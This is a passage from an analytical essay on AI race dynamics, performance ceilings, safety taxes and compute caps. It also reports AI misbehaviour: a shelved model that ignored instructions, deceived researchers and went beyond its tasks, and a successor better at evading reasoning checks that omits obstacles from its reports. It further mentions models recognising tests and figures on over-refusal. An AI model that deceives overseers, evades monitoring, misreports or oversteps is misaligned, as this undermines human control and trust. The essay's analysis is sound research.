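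A ceiling makes it much more useful to share safety knowledge with the laggard. If the leader's methods halve the laggard's danger to 0.01, the two become equal. Total risk then rises slightly without a ceiling, from 59% to 60%, but falls from 45% to 30% with a ceiling of 30. Under that ceiling, halving the leader's danger instead would lower total risk only to 37.5%, because the leader's systems were already safer.

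### Shared and individual ceilings

Developers can also have different ceilings, for instance because one knows less or has less compute. In the next table, the leader and laggard are the same as before, but each has its own ceiling.

| Leader's ceiling | Laggard's ceiling | Leader's chance of winning | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 50% | 45% |
| 30 | 15 | 67% | 30% |
| 15 | 30 | 34% | 43% |
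| None | 15 | 79% | 50% |

In the second row, both developers run a 30% risk, the leader keeps its advantage, and the winning system has an average performance of 25. A shared ceiling of 20 also gives a total risk of 30%, but the winning system's performance is only 20. Individual ceilings do better at the same risk because they let the safer developer reach higher performance.

In the third row, the leader holds back alone, stopping at 15 instead of 30. This halves its own risk, but the laggard then wins about two-thirds of the time, and total risk falls by only two points.

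The effect of removing a developer from the race also depends on whether it leads or lags. Removing one of two equal developers at a binding ceiling did not change the risk. But when a leader and a laggard share a ceiling of 30, removing the laggard lowers the risk from 45% to 30%, while removing the leader raises it to 50%.

### Racing to the precipice

The early model by Armstrong and colleagues gives every team its own maximum score. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. A team reaches its maximum, c, by giving up all safety. The payoffs are the same as in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity written as e, so a rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team.

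Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must accept a safety just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to it, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when

s = Δ/e.

At this level of safety, the second team has no reason to overtake the leader, so the leader wins. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would cut safety and pass it. If the gap is larger than e, the leader can be completely safe without being overtaken.

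With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, for example, the leader's safety is 50%. The second team could overtake only with a safety below 20%, and winning that way would be worth no more to it than letting the leader win. Raising enmity to 1 lowers the leader's safety to 30%, and lowering enmity to 0.3 raises it to 100%. A gap of zero makes disaster certain at any enmity, because neither team can let the other have any advantage.

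Armstrong and colleagues then average over the possible gaps, drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ. With μ = 1, the average chance of disaster is:

| Number of teams | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here because the best two are likely to be closer together. A larger μ makes it safer because capability then differs more between teams, and cutting safety helps a team less.

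Knowledge about rivals increases the danger in this model. With two teams, μ = 2 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is zero if teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if both know everything. A leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, whereas teams that don't know their rank expect to gain less from a small cut.

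One way to reduce enmity is to divide the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise that the winner will give a share of its profits to good causes. Suppose the share is one half, and the teams regard money going to those causes as 20% as bad as a disaster. Under the paper's formula, an enmity of 0.6 then has the same effect as an enmity of one third. With a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety rises from 50% to 90%. Both teams gain in this example, even if the leader wins and gives away half of its prize, because the prize is much more likely to exist. The result depends on the promise being credible, and a winner powerful enough to earn such profits might also be able to break the promise.

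### When a close race is safer

*Racing to the precipice* suggests that a wide gap between leader and laggard is safer than a narrow one. The draft by Stafford and colleagues includes cases where a narrow gap is safer. In the draft, deploying at the limit of its knowledge is the riskiest thing a state can do, so a state that knows more can offer the same performance with less danger by deploying one step below its limit.

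A laggard that wants to compete must therefore use its most dangerous version. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally capable version more safely. Whether it competes while it is behind depends on enmity and on what the draft calls "low-tech performance", the chance that an attempt with the weaker version ends the race instead of failing harmlessly. Under certain conditions, Stafford and colleagues prove that the product of the two decides which race is safer (Proposition 2):

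- Above a certain threshold, the laggard gambles, and the race is safer once the two are level.
- Below that threshold, the laggard waits, and the race becomes riskier when it catches up.
- If the product is no more than twice the partial implementation risk, both states wait until one has mastered the technology, and there is no risk in either case.

The conditions are that partial implementation risk is low, full implementation risk is in a middle range, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough. In numerical calculations, the pattern also appeared in many cases that did not meet these conditions.

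The draft's chart uses a full implementation risk of 11%, a partial implementation risk of 1% and a 1% chance per period of gaining knowledge. Solving the equations with these values and a low-tech performance of 14% gives the following chances that the race ends in disaster.

| Enmity | What the laggard does | One state ahead | States level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.14 | Waits, and so does the leader | 0% | 0% |
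| About 0.14 to 0.16 | Waits, and so does the leader | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| About 0.16 to 0.8 | Waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| Above about 0.8 | Deploys its most dangerous version | 41% | 6.8% |

Each attempt by a laggard that gambles has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster, if the leader doesn't end the race first. The laggard gambles anyway because it regards losing as almost as bad as disaster. The table also shows that the two halves of the proposition can differ greatly in importance. With these values, catching up prevents a very large risk when enmity is high, but adds at most a few percentage points of risk when enmity is lower.

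Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have little reason to cheat if officials are likely to catch them, and runners far behind give up. Those not quite so far behind may still win, but only by cutting corners.

The two models disagree mainly because they treat luck differently. In *Racing to the precipice*, the highest score always wins, so a leader with a large lead can act safely without risking a loss. In the draft, a laggard can win in any period, however far behind it is, and a leader that is only slightly better can't remove the laggard's temptation to try. Which model fits AI better depends on whether a weaker system deployed early could win the contest.

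The draft implies that other countries could sometimes make a race safer by helping a frustrated laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. But it suggests that reducing enmity, or persuading both sides not to deploy, may work better. Helping a weak laggard is particularly risky, because the laggard may become capable enough to gamble before it is capable enough to be careful.

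### How a cap can make a contest fiercer

Economists who study contests have found that a limit can make unequal rivals compete harder. In *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Che and Gale (1998) analyse two lobbyists competing for a political prize. The one who spends more wins it, and neither gets their money back.

Suppose the prize is worth 10 to the stronger lobbyist and 5 to the weaker one. The stronger lobbyist could guarantee a win by spending 5, since its rival would never spend more. The rival knows this and spends nothing half the time, so the stronger lobbyist can usually spend less than 5. Expected total spending is 3.75, and the stronger lobbyist wins 75% of the time.

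Now suppose nobody may spend more than 2.4. The stronger lobbyist can no longer outspend its rival. If both spend 2.4, the weaker one has an even chance of winning a prize worth 5. That chance is worth 2.5 on average, slightly more than it spends, so it stays in. Total spending rises to 4.8, and each wins half the time.

Any cap between 1.875 and 2.5 raises expected total spending in this example. A cap between 2.5 and 5 doesn't change it, and one below 1.875 reduces it. Che and Gale suggest that a limit on each firm's research spending could also increase the total and bring an innovation sooner.

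Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), in a comment also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, object that rivals can often exceed a cap if they are willing to pay for it. For example, Ehud Barak's party broke Israel's campaign finance limits in 1999 by raising $1.2 million illegally, and paid a $3.2 million fine. If exceeding the cap costs both rivals the same, the stronger one can still outspend the weaker. Kaplan and Wettstein prove that the expected total cost and the chances of winning are then the same as without a cap. Less of the money counts towards winning, however, because part of it is lost to fines and less efficient kinds of spending.

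Che and Gale's reply, *Caps on Political Lobbying* (2006), accepts this but shows that a soft cap can still raise total cost if it burdens the stronger rival more. For example, one lobbyist may be better at raising money while both are equally good at organising volunteers. A limit on money then reduces the first lobbyist's advantage, so the other competes harder.

The result also depends on who is competing. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* (Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere, 2002) finds that a lower cap can raise spending in a particular contest, but always lowers the total a government should expect before it knows how unequal the rivals are.

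### What carries over to risk-taking

A lobbyist loses the money it spends whether or not it wins, whereas a developer in the illustration faces disaster only if it wins and deploys. The proofs about spending therefore don't apply directly to risk. But a performance ceiling does make the contest more even, and this can be enough to make the race more dangerous.

With a decisiveness of k = 1, levelling the contest cancelled only part of the ceiling's benefit. In Che and Gale's model the highest spender always wins, so the contest is much more decisive. The next table uses k = 20 with the same leader and laggard.

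| Ceiling M | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's risk | Laggard's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 58% | 95% | 59% |
| 50 | 77% | 50% | 94% | 60% |
| 45 | 50% | 45% | 90% | 67.5% |
| 30 | 50% | 30% | 60% | 45% |

A ceiling of 45 raises the total risk from 59% to 67.5%, even though each developer takes less risk than before. Without a ceiling, the leader is nearly certain to win, so the laggard's very dangerous system adds little to the total risk. With the ceiling, that system has an even chance of being the one deployed. In this case, only a ceiling below about 39 makes the race safer than no ceiling.

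The same thing happens if we add a ceiling to *Racing to the precipice*. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1, the laggard has a capability of 0.7 and enmity is 0.6. Without a ceiling, the leader chooses a safety level of 50%, scores 0.5 and wins. If nobody can score above 0.45, both teams score 0.45, with safety levels of 55% for the leader and 25% for the laggard. If each then wins half of the time, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 60%. The ceiling reduces the chance of disaster only if it is below 0.35.

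So when rivals are unequal, a ceiling slightly below the leader's performance can be worse than no ceiling, particularly in a decisive contest. A much lower ceiling still reduces the risk. This qualifies the earlier result for equal rivals, where any binding ceiling reduced the risk.

Once both developers reach the ceiling, something other than performance must decide the winner, and the odds need not be even. *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying* (Pastine and Pastine, 2006) extends Che and Gale's model to a politician who already prefers one side. In this version, a cap always helps the preferred side, and once it binds, tightening it always lowers total spending. In the illustration with k = 1 and a ceiling of 30, if buyers favour the safer of two equally capable systems, so that the leader wins four times out of five, total risk is 36% instead of 45%.

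### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

The models assume that developers calculate their best choice. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave. They recruited participants online and put them in pairs, with each participant playing a company in a technology race. The analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

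In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player further ahead won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback grew with the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

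Players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would choose more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

The finding about falling behind comes from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had just played safe, each step ahead was associated with about 25% lower odds of choosing unsafe. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimate reverses, and being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play.

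The data therefore don't fully support the title. The evidence that players copied each other is much stronger. A player who had just played safe had about 80% higher odds of switching to unsafe if the opponent had just played unsafe. Even this is a correlation, since each choice also depends on earlier events in the race.

The experiment had no performance ceiling, so a trailing player could always gain ground by taking risks, and a setback harmed only the player who suffered it. The results give some reason to think that recklessness spreads between rivals, but they don't show how a laggard would behave once the leader had to stop.

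### Restrictor plates in stock-car racing

Stock-car racing has tried something close to a shared ceiling. In May 1987 Bobby Allison's car blew a tyre at Talladega, took off and tore down 100 feet of safety fencing at 210 miles per hour, almost reaching the crowded grandstand. One spectator lost an eye to debris. In 1988 NASCAR began to require restrictor plates, which make engines less powerful, at Talladega and Daytona, its two fastest tracks. *Safety at the Racetrack* (O'Roark and Wood, 2004) notes that many drivers and fans questioned whether the lower speeds had made racing safer.

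The doubt arises because the plates left cars with nearly equal power, so drivers could no longer pull away from each other, according to RACER's *All about restrictor plates*. Cars ran nose to tail in large packs, and crashes involving many cars became typical at Daytona and Talladega. NASCAR has since replaced the plates with tapered spacers, which also limit engine power. Cars at those two tracks now have 510 horsepower, compared with 670 at other tracks under the higher-power rules. After the switch to spacers, NASCAR described races at its largest ovals as especially crash-ridden in recent years.

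More crashes don't necessarily mean more injuries, because a slower car hits less hard and is less likely to fly into the crowd. The danger also has a different cause in an AI race. Packed cars crash because they are close together, whereas a performance ceiling lets a less careful developer win more often. In both cases, the limit keeps the leader from pulling away from the others.

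## Whether AI developers are near a performance ceiling

How much a ceiling matters for AI today depends on whether developers are near one. Nobody can observe the safety-performance curve directly, but developers at a binding ceiling should differ from those below it in three ways. Taking more risk should not improve their performance, safety improvements should reduce their risk by the full amount, and unequal rivals should be closer in performance.

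Researchers can measure a safeguard's effect on performance by testing the system with and without it. A developer at a hard ceiling gains no performance by dropping any safeguard, so if even the least restrictive known version of a safeguard reduces performance, the developer is below the ceiling. A safeguard that doesn't reduce performance is less informative, because the developer may be at the ceiling or may have been below the safety-performance curve, with room to improve both. The money or time a safeguard takes doesn't settle the question, since safeguards also take money and time at the ceiling.

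Google DeepMind describes the choice in similar terms. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use "performance" to mean whatever a safety measure sacrifices, such as speed, low cost or reasoning ability. They want to improve the trade-off between safety and performance, mostly by making safe designs perform better, and they recommend measuring each trade-off on realistic tasks before choosing a design.

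One of their examples suggests that safeguards can become a greater drawback as AI improves. While AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, are unreliable, asking the user to approve an expensive purchase adds little inconvenience because the user has to check the agent's work anyway. Once agents are reliable, users may prefer not to be interrupted by such requests. Near a performance ceiling, safety should instead require giving up less performance. Shah and colleagues plan for systems that exceed human ability because they see no fundamental obstacle to progress at the human level.

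### What safety training costs

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, took a model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that other researchers had already trained to reason through hard problems. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One set of refusals included short, fixed reasoning, and the other included long reasoning about the question. The table shows the model's average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests and the share of 1,000 harmful questions it answered harmfully.

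| Stage | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on long-reasoning refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Long-reasoning refusals removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 points. Short refusals removed nearly all of them but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. Short refusals lowered accuracy over three times as much as long-reasoning refusals for each additional point of safety.

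These losses are large, but the method was crude. With another model, LIMO, the long-reasoning refusals lowered accuracy on the science test from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A developer that loses performance without gaining safety is well below the curve, so this result is weak evidence of how steep the curve is.

Better methods cost much less. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained models on safety and reasoning tasks at the same time. Each training step moves the model's parameters in some direction. If g_s is the direction that improves safety and g_r the one that improves reasoning, the two conflict when their product g_s·g_r is negative. The method then replaces g_s with

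g_s − (g_s·g_r / |g_r|²) × g_r.

For example, if g_s is (3, −1) and g_r is (0, 2), the new direction is (3, 0), which still helps safety but no longer includes the part that would have undone some of the reasoning. This protects reasoning only approximately, because the effects of a step are not exactly linear.

| Model size | Safety score, before and after | General ability, before and after |
|---|---|---|
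| 1.5 billion parameters | 31.0, 82.7 | 45.9, 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 44.0, 92.8 | 65.5, 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 65.8, 94.3 | 73.4, 73.8 |

Sun and colleagues claim that this effectively eliminates the safety tax. The average scores support their claim, but the details are less favourable. One of the five general tests, the AIME mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, and the 14-billion-parameter model's average would have fallen if the model had solved one fewer. The 7-billion-parameter model lost six points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.6% to 85.3% on a broad knowledge test after the researchers applied the method to it.

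The larger drawback of safety training is that the model refuses more harmless requests, such as legitimate questions about poisons or weapons. Before this training, the smaller model wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. The version whose safety scores the table gives for the 7-billion model refused 47.7% of them. Extra training on harmless examples reduced this to 22.3% but slightly lowered the safety scores.

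*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that earlier methods reduced the tax but left a slight loss of performance. Safety training therefore reduces performance much less than Huang and colleagues' results imply, but the remaining loss still suggests that models are below a ceiling. These experiments used openly available models, and a leading company may have better methods. They also measured how models respond to harmful questions, which is only loosely related to the risk of disaster in the race models.

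### Filters, readable reasoning and testing

Companies also put filters around a model to block dangerous exchanges. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested one such system on 5,000 real conversations. The system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the share of traffic that the filters flagged to 0.05%. A lightweight check that reads the model's internal signals screens every conversation, and only suspicious ones go on to a check that needs more computing. This system uses one-fortieth as much computing as their first redesign, which used about 50% more than the original filters. These figures imply roughly 1% extra computing, though the old and new systems guard different models.

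Testers also found the new system harder to get around, so protection and usefulness improved together. OpenAI similarly claims that its GPT-6 Astra model handles unsafe requests more safely than an earlier model and refuses fewer harmless ones. Neither case is good evidence of a ceiling. If a filter's burden on the system could fall this much in a year, the earlier version had not reached the best possible balance of safety and performance.

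For a while, readable reasoning helped both safety and performance too. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer (a "chain of thought"), and Shah and colleagues point out that this improves performance and makes the models easier to oversee. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a person could follow this reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models did well on both.

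Changing a model's design does not necessarily make its reasoning harder to monitor. DiffusionGemma is a diffusion language model, which refines many words at once instead of writing them one after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) finds that its reasoning is about as easy to monitor as that of Gemma, a comparable standard model, although DiffusionGemma writes less.

The newest models look less promising. Fast Company Middle East reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers it natural for models to explain less of their work in plain language as they become more capable. He said OpenAI needs new methods to make them more "verbose". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. In some tests, it is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading checks on its reasoning, according to a passage of OpenAI's safety report quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra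 and Sol*.

Customers may add to the problem because they pay for every unit of text. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model scored higher than its predecessor on long assignments while producing 22% less text. If longer reasoning is easier to monitor, as earlier research suggests, then asking a model to explain itself more fully would help monitoring but cost customers more. These sources don't measure how much it would reduce performance.

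The main drawback of pre-release testing is that it delays release, especially if the results are bad. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but cancelled it after internal tests and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an update than planned. Such a delay would also hurt a developer at a performance ceiling if being first brought customers.

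### Where improvements go, and how close rivals are

Testing whether developers keep the full benefit of a safety improvement would require knowing what they would have released without it. The closest substitute is to compare successive models.

GPT-6.2 Astra behaves about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, although it is more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It is also more capable, and is the first model OpenAI has released at the level it calls High for AI self-improvement. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2, also released in November, does as well as or better than its recent models on most alignment measures. Both companies appear to have used safety work partly to keep behaviour steady while ability rose, as developers would if they were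 still below a performance ceiling.

Risk may also be rising even when test scores are steady. A model that oversteps its instructions as often as the last one can do more damage if it is better at breaking into computers. Tests also become less reliable if models recognise them, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did.

The leading companies are close in performance. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single capability index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 164. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the two-point gap equals about seven weeks of progress.

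Developers at a shared ceiling would be this close, but equally matched developers would be too without one, as in the original illustration, where both settle at 60. Companies that hire from each other and buy similar chips are likely to progress at similar rates. Their models also differ on particular tasks. On the index, Astra led in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software engineering. On RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated robot, Fable 5.2 scores 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra 29.8%, a larger gap than a common ceiling would leave.

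### Saturated tests and rising ability

Once models solve nearly every problem in a test, their scores stop rising even if their ability keeps improving. Among the models that Sun and colleagues started from, going from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised the score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, only from 92.8% to 94.0%. The same change added 10 points on the programming test and 19 on the knowledge test. Someone who looked only at MATH-500 would conclude that the larger model was hardly better.

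Broader measures show no sign of levelling off. In another analysis by Epoch AI, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as in the two years before, speeding up in April 2024. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 ten months later, though Epoch revises its scores slightly between editions. Progress since then has been rapid on some tests. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a software engineering test, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1.

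AI models also have room to improve at ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

If a performance index is rising, developers are not at a fixed ceiling, but they could be at a ceiling that research keeps raising. Determining whether they are at such a ceiling requires knowing whether they are holding anything back.

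### Limits on tasks, inputs and spending

Some tasks have ceilings of their own. Once a model sorts customer emails correctly, a stronger model can't sort them any better. According to the newsletter SemiAnalysis, Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) therefore left industries such as government and real estate out of its test of leading models. Anthropic itself recommends a cheaper model, Opus 5.5, for most tasks, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (thezvi) finds Fable 5.2 no better for most everyday purposes.

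Companies are also competing on price, as we would expect if buyers already had enough performance. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below its predecessor, and Fable 5.2 is cheaper than Fable 5.1. OpenAI says its smaller GPT-6.2 Sol comes within half a percentage point of GPT-6.2 Astra on one programming test, at about a fifth of the cost. Falling prices alone don't prove that demand for performance is weakening, since more efficient software and chips also lower them.

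Even if most buyers are satisfied, this may do little for safety, because developers can reach a ceiling on everyday tasks and still race in cybersecurity, biology and AI research. SemiAnalysis included all three in its test of fields where it expects stronger models to matter most, and OpenAI checks its models for dangerous abilities in each of them.

A shortage of inputs seems unlikely to stop progress soon. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, assessed Anthropic's research in October 2026 and found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, according to Globaia. A shortage of electricity would reduce the compute available, which would mostly limit the speed of progress. METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times. Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't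 verify much of the assessment.

### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest sign that a company could build a stronger model than it was deploying. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help. In internal tests, it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

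OpenAI's decision to scrap the earlier release doesn't show how much it was willing to give up for safety. OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Business customers would dislike an assistant that opens applications without permission, so the model may just have been a poor product. OpenAI was also seeking new investment and had recently disclosed security incidents involving its test models, which made another failure especially damaging.

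GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months later. OpenAI had briefly paused training of its most capable systems, then resumed it with their internet access cut off. The replacement was not safer in every respect. Tests showed that users could get around its safeguards more easily, so OpenAI had to adjust when it refuses high-risk requests. The delay therefore looks more like time spent on repairs under commercial pressure than lasting restraint.

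OpenAI's restrictions on access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities are more direct evidence that safeguards reduce performance. OpenAI rates the model "critical" in cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI reserved the strongest of these abilities for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI planned to extend access later through a programme for defensive work. Anthropic similarly offers one underlying model to the public as Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards against misuse, and to vetted cybersecurity and biomedical organisations as Mythos 5.2.

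The companies' decision to offer less restricted versions suggests that these safeguards remove something customers want, though the arrangement could also limit the companies' legal liability or reassure governments. Checking customers changes the trade-off between safety and performance, because a security firm that passes the checks keeps the performance while most of the people who might misuse it don't get it. This helps prevent misuse but does much less to address the risk of a model acting against everyone's intentions.

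Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is harder to interpret. The company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The race models predict this behavior for a developer below the ceiling with a rival close behind. The condition about a lead also resembles the result in *Racing to the precipice* that a leader chooses full safety only when its advantage is large enough.

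But a pause delays a company even at a ceiling, so a company competing to be first might still have made the same change. Anthropic may also have concluded that pausing alone would achieve little, because a less careful rival would then be more likely to win. The change is therefore good evidence of competitive pressure but only weak evidence about whether developers are near a ceiling.

These decisions and the measured safety taxes suggest that the leading companies are below any general performance ceiling, even though performance on many everyday tasks has reached a ceiling.

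### Why safety may not have a single price

Reading a company's decisions this way assumes that the company weighs safety against performance consistently. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* questions this assumption. A developer's "safety budget" is the amount of usefulness it will give up for safety. If the developer uses that budget efficiently, it chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. Better safety methods then reduce risk more for the same budget, and a larger budget reduces it further.

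This is a fairly good description of a careful developer in a hurry, or of one whose own staff can demand safety measures up to some total cost. It is inaccurate when the pressure comes from people with other priorities or beliefs. A company that wants to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed employees will choose the measures that satisfy them at the lowest cost. It may adopt an expensive safeguard that outsiders can see, and skip a cheap one that would reduce risk more.

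When a company gives up a lot for one safeguard, we can't infer how much it would give up for a different one. For example, OpenAI's willingness to delay a model after a public scandal is weak evidence of whether it would slow its products down to keep their reasoning readable.

Redwood Research argues that if faster progress brings diminishing returns, a developer that becomes more capable will put more resources into safety. This also gives a reason to expect more caution near a ceiling, at least from a reasonable developer, because further progress would bring very small returns and the developer would lose little by slowing down. A company that acts mainly to satisfy outsiders could slow down just as easily, but it might put the freed resources into whatever those outsiders happened to notice.

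## Ceilings set by rule or agreement

If AI developers are still below any general performance ceiling, a law or an agreement could create one. In the illustration, unrestrained developers settle at a performance of 60 and the best ceiling is 25. To work like a technical limit, a rule has to set the ceiling low enough, cover every serious rival, and limit either performance or something that rises and falls with it.

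Every developer would comply with a limit above 60, so full compliance is weak evidence that a rule is working. A regulator would learn more if developers clustered at or near the limit or lobbied to raise it.

Coverage matters because developers outside the rule keep racing. The next table shows the chance that the race ends in disaster when a ceiling of 25 applies to some or all of the developers in the illustration.

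| Developers under the ceiling | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None of two | 60% | 77.8% |
| One of two | 47% | 52% |
| None of five | 64.3% | 83.3% |
| Four of five | 39% | 55% |
| All | 25% | 25% |

At k = 1, a ceiling that covers four of the five developers removes nearly two-thirds of the excess risk. It removes only about half at k = 5, where the contest is more decisive and the developer left out wins about 94% of the time.

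### Why a compute cap loosens over time

Performance is hard to define and harder to verify from outside. Training compute is easier to verify, because a leading model needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a treaty that limits compute. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP.

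A fixed compute cap becomes less restrictive over time because developers keep finding algorithms that get more out of the same compute. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a run at a fixed cap C after t years is equivalent to a run using C·gᵗ of compute with today's algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that estimates g at between 2 and 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. Counting only the models with the best algorithms of their time raises its central estimate to 9.

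The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed cap. The table shows how long that cap would keep developers below the performance those runs reach now.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until a run at 10²⁴ FLOP matches one at 10²⁶ today |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 2.6 |
| 9 times | 2.1 |

Progress under a cap might be slower than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many efficiency gains grow with the amount of compute. An earlier estimate put the gain over ten years at 22,000 times, or about 2.7 times a year. For runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the paper suggests the gain could be as little as 20 times, which is less than chips improved over the same period. Most of the measured progress came from a single change, the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer,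 which today's language models use. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundred million times larger than 10¹⁶, so this effect may not slow progress under the treaty by much, but the finding does suggest that some gains are available only to developers who keep scaling up.

A training cap also leaves out methods that improve a model after training, for example by letting it use more compute on each answer.

Regulators could lower the cap every year to compensate. At a sixfold yearly gain, the cap would have to fall below 5 × 10²¹ FLOP within three years, which is under the level where the draft treaty begins monitoring. Scher and colleagues allow for changing the thresholds, but they mainly rely on restricting research into better algorithms. This is much more intrusive than counting chips, and inspectors would have to enforce it through interviews and whistleblowers as well as data-center visits.

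### A race between three labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan asks how much a common rule would slow three labs. The model covers a takeoff period, from an AI that automates coding to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research, devotes 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. If there is none, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

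Suppose a lab considers taking one month longer. The delay gives safety research more time, which lowers the total hazard (the monthly chance of catastrophe, added up over the period) by some amount V. The lab counts only a third of V, because its two rivals bear the rest. Against this, it loses 0.25% of its payoff to discounting and another 2.5% because its chance of winning falls. It accepts the delay only if

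V/3 ≥ 2.75%, so V ≥ 8.25%.

If a rule slows all three labs together, their odds of winning don't change and all of V counts. Delay is then worthwhile whenever V is at least 0.25%.

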